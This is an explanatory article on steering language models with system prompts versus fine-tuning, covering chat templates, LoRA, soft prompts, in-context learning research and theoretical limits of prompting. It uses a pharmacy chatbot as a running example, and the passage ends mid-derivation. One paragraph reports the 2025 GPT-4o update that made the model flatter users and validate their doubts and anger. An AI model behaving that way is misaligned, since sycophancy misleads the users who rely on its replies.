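# Prompting and Fine-Tuning as Ways to Control Language Models, and the Limits of In-Context Learning for Complex Instructions

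## What a prompt changes and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents all run on this operation. A company that builds such a product usually takes an existing model and tries to make it play a role, keep to a format and follow certain rules.

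Developers can control a language model in two main ways. They can write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's role, format and rules. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change some or all of its weights, the numbers inside the network that earlier training set. Writing a prompt is much easier, but it's less clear how much control a prompt gives, especially when it contains many rules that have to work together.

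### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot on its website, and a developer writes a system prompt with eight rules:

1. Speak as the pharmacy's assistant.
2. Reply in JSON (a structured text format that other software can read) with the fields "answer" and "urgent".
3. Use at most 120 words.
4. Use the customer's language.
5. Decline other subjects.
6. Give no doses for children under 12.
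7. If an overdose is mentioned, give the emergency number first and ignore rule 3.
8. Disclose no order without its number.

Most of these are constraints, single requirements that a reader can judge met or not met, and each looks easy on its own. Suppose a father writes in Polish that his four-year-old has drunk half a bottle of ibuprofen syrup, and asks how much would have been safe. The reply has to be in Polish and in JSON, lead with the emergency number and leave out any dose, and it may run past 120 words. Rule 7 overrides rule 3 but not rule 2. It also doesn't specify whether "first" means the first characters of the whole reply, which would break the JSON, or the first words inside the "answer" field. An instruction like this is compositional, meaning that its parts combine by conjunction, sequence, condition or exception, and a reader has to combine them to know what it requires.

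Eight rules is on the high side but not unrealistic. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from custom chatbots published on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, and counted the "guardrails" in each, meaning specifications that can be objectively passed or failed. The prompts averaged 5.1 guardrails. One of their examples, a prompt for a chatbot that plays a duck in Baltimore's harbour, has seven.

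### The model as a probability distribution

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $x$ for the user's input and $y$ for the response. The model is then a conditional probability distribution, $P_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response to that prompt and that input. Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is a product:

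$$P_\theta(y \mid s, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the response token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it. A program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Prompting changes $s$ and leaves $\theta$ as it was, while fine-tuning changes $\theta$. Either way, the developer influences $y$ only through the probabilities. For example, the JSON reply required by rule 2 has to open with a curly bracket, and the text of the rule raises the probability of that bracket at the first position to, say, 0.99. Nothing in the formula separately checks the rule, so if the program samples from the distribution as it stands, about one reply in a hundred will open with something else.

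*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) describes two ways earlier text can steer later text. It can affect what the network extracts from the input, and it can shift the distribution over the next token. In the paper's example, putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" much more likely. In-context learning is the general name for changes in behaviour that come from text in the input, without changes to the weights.

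In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026), prompting searches among the behaviours that a fixed model can already produce, while fine-tuning changes which behaviours the model can produce. A fine-tuned model still takes a prompt, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. Partly for this reason, *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender performance by language models, avoided fine-tuning. Keeping the weights fixed let the study attribute differences in behaviour to the prompt.

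### The system prompt as text among text

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains that the model receives a chat as "just a sequence of tokens", although a chat window shows separate messages. The developer's program supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where a turn begins or ends.

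For the pharmacy, a typical sequence starts with the eight rules, between markers that open and close the system's turn. The father's message follows, between markers that open and close the user's turn. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that if the developer forgets this last marker, the model may continue the father's message instead of answering it.

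This layout matches ChatML, a format from OpenAI that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* reproduces, but there is no universal standard. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model and use different markers, and feeding either one the wrong markers makes its performance drastically worse. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI splits the material in front of the conversation into a system message, with settings such as reasoning effort, and a developer message, with instructions such as "Always respond in riddles". Software then renders both into tokens. The template for DeepSeek's R1 simply puts the system text at the front with no marker of its own. Mu and colleagues found that R1 did badly on many of their tests of system-prompt following, and they read the bare template as a sign that DeepSeek had not made such behaviour a priority. (The missing marker may or may not be a cause.)

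So a marker means something to a model only because of training. The text it marks also gets its authority from training. Mu and colleagues write that system message precedence is "not directly programmed but learned by models".

### Where the weights come from

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer trains the model to predict the next token over a huge body of text to produce a base model. A base model given the pharmacy's eight rules might well write a ninth instead of following them.

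Instruction tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it follows instructions in general. The objective is still next-token prediction. In the formulation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, with their single context split into $s$ and $x$, training adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\sum_{(s,x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

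over the examples. In plain words, it makes the good responses more probable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to imitate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from a second model trained on people's comparisons of outputs. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes this method, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method that trains the model on pairs of preferred and less preferred responses, without having it generate new ones during training.

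A developer who fine-tunes a commercial model is adding one more round on top of all this.

### Low-rank adapters and soft prompts

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and so produces a second model as large as the first. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that is a checkpoint of about 350 gigabytes per task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns only a correction to it:

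$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. GPT-3 has square matrices with 12,288 rows. A $W_0$ of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 together hold 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. With rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the GPT-3 checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running the model still requires the original 350 gigabytes. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the adapter causes no delay.

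LoRA's small correction mostly does as much as full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, and its results also suffered when the adapters covered only the attention matrices, as they had in the original LoRA work. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, estimates that LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning. The supervised experiments measured how well the model predicts the training text, so they don't directly show whether an adapter could make a model obey eight rules at once, though capacity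 is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Soft prompts fall between prompting and fine-tuning. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors that need not correspond to any words, whereas a hard prompt, like the pharmacy's rules, consists of ordinary tokens. Li and Liang placed trainable vectors in front of the input, at every layer of the network, and adjusted them by gradient descent while keeping the model's own weights frozen. In the notation above, training changes $s$. With 0.1% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, their prefix did about as well at turning tables into sentences but somewhat worse at summarising news (35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary). Prompt tuning, a simpler variant that *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) covers, adds trainable vectors only at the input and works better in larger models.

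*Prompt Tuning for Natural Language to SQL with Embedding Fine-Tuning and RAG* (2025) describes hard prompts as easier to interpret than soft prompts but generally less effective. Hu and colleagues found prefix-tuning, a soft-prompt method, difficult to optimise, and the prefix uses up part of the input length. Training a prefix also requires examples and access to the network's gradients, so in practice it is closer to fine-tuning than the word "prompt" suggests.

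### Choosing between the two controls

A hard prompt takes some hours to write and test, and the model has to process the same few hundred tokens with every request. Fine-tuning requires data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50, and says developers should have a reliable way of measuring results before they begin. Such small numbers can be enough. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) reports that models trained to sound conversational beat a system prompt with as few as 100 synthetic examples. Tone, however, is a single quality that every training example can display. The pharmacy would need examples of overdoses, orders without numbers and questions about children, in several languages, including some examples that combine these.

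OpenAI once used both controls on the same problem, a day apart, which allows an unusually clean comparison of their speed. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The rollout finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier weights, which took around 24 hours. Training a corrected model would presumably have taken longer, since the earlier weights already existed.

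In the same episode, Willison (2025) posted the difference between the old and new prompts as ordinary text in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, so anyone could see that the old one contained an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. Nobody can read a change in weights that way. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the system message, but the company's later account mainly blamed training, where several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. Reading a prompt shows what the developer asked for, but testing is still needed to find out how the model responds.

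Prompting is increasingly the more accessible method, at least for closed models. Anyone who can send requests to a model can usually write a system prompt for it. Fine-tuning requires either downloadable weights or a provider that offers training as a service, and OpenAI is withdrawing that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, those without recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers cannot create new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Open models such as Llama and Qwen can still be fine-tuned.

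A system prompt acts only while it is in the input, so the program has to send it every time. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and that change stays whatever the input contains. Through context distillation, a developer can train a model to behave without the prompt as it does with it. But a fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026, along with the base model. The pharmacy could paste its eight rules into a successor's prompt within minutes, but it would have to test them again because the same $s$ would now condition a different $\theta$.

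### The argument against relying on a prompt

For most developers, then, prompting is the default, and the worry is whether it is reliable enough for a rule like number 6 or 7. There is a five-step argument that it isn't:

1. A prompt only conditions a fixed model.
2. Following a prompt is learned generalisation, not execution.
3. That generalisation is weaker for combinations than for their parts.
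4. Real system prompts are combinations.
5. So a prompt alone cannot enforce roles, formats or safety rules.

Enforcement here means making a violation impossible, or rarer than a stated rate, whatever the input.

Step 1 nearly restates $P_\theta(y \mid s, x)$ and leaves open how much a fixed model can already do. Steps 2 and 3 are empirical, and better training could narrow the gap in step 3. The count of 5.1 guardrails per prompt gives step 4 some support, although a list of separate rules is a simpler combination than a rule with an exception. The move to step 5 needs the most care, because a weaker method may still be adequate. For some rules, a developer might accept one failure in a thousand. Fine-tuning also yields a probability distribution and depends on learned generalisation, so if steps 1 and 2 ruled out enforcement by prompt, they would rule out enforcement by fine-tuning as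 well.

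## Is following a system prompt in-context learning?

Following a system prompt is in-context learning in the broad sense introduced above, but most research on in-context learning has a narrower subject. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) defines it as performing a new task after reading a small number of examples, and a system prompt like the pharmacy's contains no examples. Findings about examples may not apply to written rules, and neither sense of in-context learning would explain why a developer's rule should outrank a customer's request.

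### Three ways to follow a prompt

Rule 2 of the pharmacy's prompt requires JSON with the fields "answer" and "urgent". Instead of writing the rule, the developer could get this format by putting three customer messages in the prompt, each followed by a correct JSON reply. A model that then answers a fourth message in JSON has learned the task from examples.

Following the rule, by contrast, is obeying a written instruction. The rule describes the format without giving an example, so the model has to connect the word "JSON" with a format it learned in training. The same sentence might work just as well in a customer's message.

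Now suppose a customer asks for plain text and the model keeps replying in JSON, but it would have replied in plain text if the system prompt had asked for that and the customer had asked for JSON. In that case, the model follows the rule because the rule is in the system slot, the part of the input between the markers for the system's turn.

We can't tell from a JSON reply alone which of these happened. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the system slot only by moving the same sentence from one slot to another or by making two messages conflict. Few of the experiments below use either method.

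### What "implicit" means

This obedience is implicit, meaning that no component of the model stores the rule as a rule or checks the reply against it. The pharmacy's website could hold the rule explicitly, in a few lines of code that reject any reply that isn't valid JSON, but nothing in the model corresponds to that code. The network turns the tokens of rule 2 into activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, and these shift the probabilities of later tokens.

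Researchers can find representations of tasks and instructions in a model's activations, though these representations don't check the finished reply. A model that reasons in text before answering can write "the reply must be JSON" and check its draft, which probably helps. But the check is also generated text, so it can contain mistakes like any other output.

### Attention heads and function vectors

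The first detailed accounts of the mechanism concerned examples. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. This lets a model repeat a sequence that never occurred in its training data. The paper also presents evidence that these heads play a major part in in-context learning beyond literal copying.

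*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads that matter most when a model picks up a task from examples, such as turning singular nouns into plurals or countries into capitals. In GPT-J, an older open model, the most influential heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Some were induction heads, while others showed the same attention pattern on examples but did not copy patterns from random repeated tokens. Researchers can extract a function vector from the activity of such heads. This is a compact representation of the task that they can apply in another run of the model. "Task vector" is a closely related term from the same year. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads and function-vector heads as distinct but correlated. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also separates heads that read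 the labels in the examples from heads that read the new question. In each of two models, a circuit of just over 100 heads reproduced the behaviour by itself.

Models seem to use partly different mechanisms to follow written instructions and to learn from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from examples and from instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads mattered only for examples, some only for instructions and some for both. Applying both vectors together brought additional benefit, which would be odd if they encoded the same thing. Findings about how models learn from examples therefore may not hold for written instructions.

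*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traced instructions directly and found that information from the end of the instruction was crucial for a correct answer. In one case, the instruction had two sentences, and the first was complete in itself. The model relied mostly on the representation it had formed by the first full stop, although the second sentence added to the task. This is a single case, and the path-tracing covered only OLMo models with one billion weights. If this pattern held more widely, it would matter for the pharmacy, because rule 7 amends rule 3.

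### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

A more general result treats the prompt as if it edited the model. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that feed-forward network. Let $a_s$ be the attention output at the current token when the system prompt is present, and $a$ the output at the same token when it is absent. With the prompt, the feed-forward network starts by computing $Wa_s$. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that it would compute the same thing without the prompt if $W$ changed by

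$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_s - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

The proof is short. Because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, multiplying out gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_s - a) = Wa_s$$

$\Delta W$ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1, the same form as a LoRA adapter with $r = 1$. Many other matrices would have the same effect on $a$, but this one is the smallest, and it leaves $W$ unchanged in every direction perpendicular to $a$.

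Prompting differs from fine-tuning in an important way. Both $a$ and $a_s$ depend on the current token, so every token needs its own $\Delta W$, whereas a LoRA adapter applies one correction to every input. Dherin and colleagues infer that, for transformers in general, no fixed update can represent a context exactly. For a one-layer transformer doing linear regression, they did fit an approximate update, which they call a "thought patch", to as many as 100 queries, and it came close to the full model's accuracy on 100 unseen queries.

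In this work, "implicit" also has a narrower meaning: the prompted model gives the same output as a patched model would, but the computer never calculates $\Delta W$ when the model runs.

The assumptions are mild. The simplest version requires a nonzero $a$ and a single layer with no shortcut that adds its input back to its output. An appendix covers stacks of layers with such shortcuts, which require an additional vector correction. That version relies on bias terms that current models such as Gemma and Llama have dropped. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for these models. For Gemma, it needs rank-1 patches to two matrices in each layer and a change to a scaling vector. It also requires that no component of the feed-forward output be exactly zero, and the plain formula becomes unstable at low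 numerical precision.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this with a written instruction, which is more relevant here than regression. They asked instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, patched the weights separately for each token, and got nearly the same probabilities as with the prompt. To compute the patches, they first had to run the model with the prompt and record each layer's target output.

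The result is sound, but it explains very little about why a model follows instructions. The algebra holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. If the pharmacy's chatbot ignores rule 6 and gives a dose for a four-year-old, some $\Delta W$ reproduces that reply just as exactly. The equivalence shows that a prompt can act like an edit to the weights, but not why the chatbot's weights turn the words "give no doses" into an edit that suppresses doses.

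Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as a form of gradient descent, in which each new prompt token moves the weights a little further. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. The description is more informative when the prompt contains numerical examples. With simplified attention and suitably chosen weights, the update equals one step of least-squares regression on those examples. In a trained model, the implicit updates also reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did. But rule 6 contains no input-output pairs, so there is no regression error for the model to reduce.

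Most rival theories share this limitation. Li and colleagues interpret in-context learning as a rapid distillation of the model's knowledge, in which the examples set up a small internal model, and they derive a bias that grows as the examples differ more from the target task. They also call the mechanism "poorly understood". Bayesian accounts, in which the model infers from the prompt which task it faces, are easier to extend to instructions.

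### Base models that follow instructions

If the architecture doesn't explain why models follow system prompts, training must. A good way to find out which stage of training matters is to test how well a base model follows instructions when given only a prompt, with no further training.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got surprisingly good results from untuned models through prompting alone. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, consisting of a general system prompt and three carefully styled question-and-answer examples. They tested it on their own set of 1,000 instructions, with OpenAI models scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Untuned Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also beat its tuned version, by 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7B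 scored lower than its tuned version, by 4.33 to 4.47.

They had reason to expect this from comparing Llama-2-7B-chat with its base model. They had the tuned model write replies, then checked how the base model ranked each token it chose. The chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in openings, connecting words, and refusals or warnings. On this view, tuning changes style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. But a few positions can decide whether a reply obeys a rule. One wrong token at the start breaks the pharmacy's JSON, and rules 5 and 6 call for words like "sorry" and "cannot", which were among those that shifted.

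In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) then tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established benchmark that scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Most tuned models did better than base models with URIAL. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher only with Llama-2-70B and an early Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned models' lead was much larger on the second turn. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned version from March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

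Part of the second-turn collapse occurred because the examples were all single-turn. With two-turn examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the official tuned model reached 7.73. With prompting, first-turn scores levelled off after roughly 10 to 30 examples. When Zhao and colleagues gave prompting and fine-tuning the same small set of good examples, they did about equally well on first turns, and prompting was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data, up to 4,000 examples, and its second-turn scores held up even though its training data was all single-turn.

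URIAL's prompt contains both written rules and examples, so Zhao and colleagues could remove one and keep the other. In Mistral-7B, removing the rules made almost no difference on either turn. The examples mattered much more, mostly because of their answers. Showing answers without the questions scored nearly as well as showing both (6.94 against 6.99). Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered scores sharply. With six examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 7.81 to 2.13. The base model was thus learning from examples far more than obeying instructions. However, URIAL's rules cover general virtues such as honesty and politeness, and MT-Bench doesn't check them one by one. A base model might respond more to a concrete rule about JSON.

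Part of URIAL's success wasn't due to the prompt. With the same settings for picking tokens, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they said may still be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### How much instruction tuning has to teach

Pretraining evidently teaches a model something about which response belongs to which instruction. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. For the base model, the figure was 2.4%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024)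 used nearly the same procedure and also found that models could process instructions without training on them.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model can already match responses to instructions, but assigns all such responses a low probability compared with other ways to continue the text. They checked this by comparing the probability of an instruction's real response with that of a good response to some other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B gave the real response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. Under this explanation, training on responses alone works by making responses more likely in general.

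Even training on poems alone raised the win rate to 22.9%, and the model wrote ordinary answers when the request was far from poetry. Training Llama-2-7B on chess games had no such effect (its win rate was 2.1%). In the earlier paper *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained models on task descriptions stripped of everything except the permitted outputs, and on examples with wrong answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the originals. With little training data, instruction tuning scored 43% on classification tasks and random guessing scored 42.6%, so much of the apparent learning may have been learning which outputs were allowed.

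These studies suggest that instruction following is probably easy to achieve for a single question. But a judge's preference for one answer over another doesn't measure whether a model follows all eight rules in a prompt or only seven, and none of the experiments gave the system prompt any special authority.

### Training on varied system prompts

*RNR* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the pharmacy's problem. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon noticed that public instruction-tuning datasets usually had one fixed system prompt, such as a line telling the model to be helpful and honest, and that models trained on them often ignored a developer's rules. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had methods for training models to follow such rules, but outside researchers did not have access to them.

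For each instruction in Alpaca, a public dataset, the researchers drew a number from 0 to 8 and had Claude-2 write a role with that many rules. They then had a model write a response that followed both the rules and the instruction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the resulting triples of system prompt, instruction and response. For comparison, they trained the same base model on Claude-2's responses to the original instructions, once with a fixed system prompt and once with none. They repeated the procedure with 50,000 instructions from UltraChat, another public dataset.

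They tested the models on three sets of prompts, with 50, 495 and 805 items, and Claude-2.1 judged whether each reply met each rule. The table gives averages over the three sets. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual rules a model met, and the all-constraints rate is the share of prompts for which it met every rule.

| System prompts in training | Alpaca, per-constraint | Alpaca, all-constraints | UltraChat, per-constraint | UltraChat, all-constraints |
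|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 61.5% | 37.1% | 64.9% | 42.5% |
| None | 68.9% | 47.1% | 72.9% | 52.6% |
| Varied roles and rules | 81.2% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 66.3% |

The paper's headline improvements of 37.4% and 26.1% over the better baseline are relative gains in the all-constraints rate, equal to 17.6 and 13.7 percentage points. Even after the training, the model violated at least one constraint in about a third of cases.

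Training with a fixed system prompt was worse than training with none, probably because a prompt $s$ that is the same in every example doesn't help predict the correct response, so the model can learn to ignore it. When the prompts varied, the correct response depended on $s$, so the model had to use it. About 1,000 examples with varied prompts were enough for a significant improvement.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Claude-2.1 agreed with the majority of three human evaluators only 74% of the time, although the humans themselves agreed only 77% of the time. All the tests were single-turn. On the Alpaca data, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 43.4 without a system prompt to 41.2 with varied ones. The benefit also shrank in a larger model, Llama-2-13B, where varied prompts reached an all-constraints rate of 69.3% against 61.9% for training with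 none, a gain of 7.4 points.

In *RNR*, Vicuna-7B, which others had also made from Llama-2 but without this data, reached 63.2% on the same tests, barely below the Alpaca-trained model's 64.7%. Following system prompts clearly depends on training, and training on varied system prompts is effective, but good instruction data of other kinds may work nearly as well.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement depended on the system slot. When the researchers put the rules in the user's message instead, using IFEval, a benchmark that checks compliance with a program, the share of responses that followed every rule rose from 19.4% to 31.6% under strict scoring. Much of what the model learned was apparently to follow written rules wherever they appear. The test prompts weren't designed to have users contradict the system prompt, so the results can't show whether the model had learned to prioritize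 the developer's instructions over the user's.

### Why "only in-context learning" is wrong

A model follows a system prompt only implicitly, since nothing stores or checks the rules. It does so through in-context learning in the broad sense. The RNR model was tested on roles and rules that were not in its training data, so it could only get them from the prompt. If the pharmacy deletes rule 2, nothing would lead the model to produce the two fields.

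Following a system prompt also depends on training. The same text in the same slot had very different effects on the three versions of Llama-2-7B, which differed only in their fine-tuning data. Developers now train models directly on system prompts, sometimes with user messages that conflict with them. As noted earlier, the system slot's authority also comes from training. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to take rules from the system slot, and the prompt supplies the particular rules.

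This supports the second step of the argument against prompts, that a model follows them by learned generalisation and doesn't execute them. It also means that choosing between prompting and fine-tuning is partly choosing who does the fine-tuning. A pharmacy that writes only a prompt still depends on the model developer's system-prompt training, and usually can't see what that training covered.

The number of rules in the training prompts can affect how well a model follows longer prompts. The RNR paper also tested its model on 100 prompts with 10 to 15 rules. The model still beat the ordinary instruction-tuned model, but its performance dropped more sharply than it had between 0 and 8 rules. The researchers suspected this was because it had never trained on more than eight. The pharmacy's prompt, with eight rules, would be at the upper end of the training range.

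## What a prompt cannot make a fixed model do

When the pharmacy's chatbot breaks a rule, the developer will usually reword the prompt and try again. Rewording can only help if some prompt would produce the right behaviour, and the fact that a prompt only conditions a fixed model doesn't settle whether such a prompt exists. Researchers have proved several theorems about this since 2023 that seem to contradict each other. Some show that no prompt can produce certain behaviours, while others show that a prompt can make a transformer compute anything a computer can.

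### The prompt as evidence about a task

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), pretraining is practice on many tasks. A task, written $\tau$, is a probability distribution over texts, such as "flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time" or, more loosely, "customer questions answered in JSON". The training texts carry no labels that identify the task. To predict the next token with the least average error, a model has to mix the predictions of all the tasks, giving each one a weight according to how probable it is after the text so far:

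$$P(y_t \mid s, y_{<t}) = \int P(y_t \mid \tau, s, y_{<t})\,P(\tau \mid s, y_{<t})\,d\tau$$

(To keep the formula short, $y_{<t}$ here includes the user's message.) Before the conversation starts, the weights depend only on the prompt:

$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

$P(\tau)$ is how common the task was in pretraining, and $P(s \mid \tau)$ is how likely the task is to produce text like the prompt. A prompt is therefore evidence about which task the model faces. The words "reply in JSON" are more common in documents that later contain JSON, so they raise the probability of tasks that involve JSON.

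An optimal prompt would make this mixture predict as well as a model built for the target. Genewein and colleagues show that such a prompt always exists if the target is a single task that pretraining covered, that is, a task $\tau^*$ with $P(\tau^*) > 0$. A long enough sequence of ordinary tokens then puts nearly all the mixture's weight on $\tau^*$.

Prompting a fixed model can fail for two kinds of target. The first combines several tasks, because evidence in the prompt tends to concentrate the weight on a single task. The second is a task unlike any in pretraining, because a prompt can change the weights of the components in the model's mixture but can't add a new one. It's hard to say which tasks are new to a large language model in this sense, because nobody has a list of what pretraining covered. Real networks also only approximate the ideal mixture, though the approximation should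 improve as models do.

### One coin and two coins

The experiments behind this account use coin flips, for which the ideal predictor is known exactly. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins whose bias (the probability of heads) was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best prediction for heads on the next flip is

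$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A hard prompt for this predictor is a sequence of made-up flips, which add to $h$ and $t$. Suppose the target is a single coin with bias 0.2. A prefix of one head and five tails gives $2/8 = 0.25$, which is close, but real flips soon change the prediction. A prefix of 199 heads and 799 tails gives exactly 0.2, and ten more heads only move it to $210/1010$, or about 0.21. The longer the prefix, the closer the predictor comes to behaving as if the bias were fixed.

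Now suppose the target is an even mixture of two coins, one with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8. Someone picks one at random and flips it repeatedly. The right prediction starts at 0.5, moves quickly to 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips show which coin it is, and then stays there. The table gives the probability of another head after a run of heads.

| Heads in a row | No prefix | Prefix of 3 heads and 3 tails | Correct for the mixture |
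|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Without a prefix, the predictor does well for two flips and then overshoots. The balanced prefix brings it close at ten heads, but makes it too slow before that and leaves it too high at twenty. No other prefix of flips does better than a similar compromise. The mixture requires a distribution over biases with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, but pretraining on uniformly random coins starts the predictor with a flat distribution, which any sequence of flips turns into one with a single peak.

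The researchers then compared several ways of adapting the trained networks. They tried all 64 hard prefixes of six flips, trained soft prompts of six vectors, and fine-tuned the weights, both fully and with LoRA. For the single coin, soft prompting reached optimal performance and most kinds of fine-tuning did very well, but the best hard prefix fell short. For the two-coin mixture, no prefix, hard or soft, reached the optimum. Soft prompting improved the predictions, but even 25 vectors weren't enough to make them optimal. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum, though the researchers tested LoRA only on the transformer.

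The soft-prompt failure is an experimental finding, because the theory covers only prefixes of real coin flips, and a trained vector can put a network into states that no flips would produce. In an untrained transformer, soft prompts even came fairly close to the optimum on the two-coin mixture, though performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning.

The rule about mixtures also has exceptions. If pretraining had used only two coins, a balanced prefix would leave both plausible. If pretraining had included sequences that began with a description of a mixture and continued with flips drawn from it, a short description would be an optimal prompt. Genewein and colleagues call this construction artificial, but a written instruction is more like a description of the target than a sample from it, and ordinary text often describes something and then presents it.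 So the failure on two-coin mixtures is probably a better guide to prompts made of examples than to written rules.

### What a prefix does to attention

A second limit comes from the way attention works and doesn't depend on the Bayesian account. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive it for a single attention layer. Take one attention head without a prefix. The head computes a score $z_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

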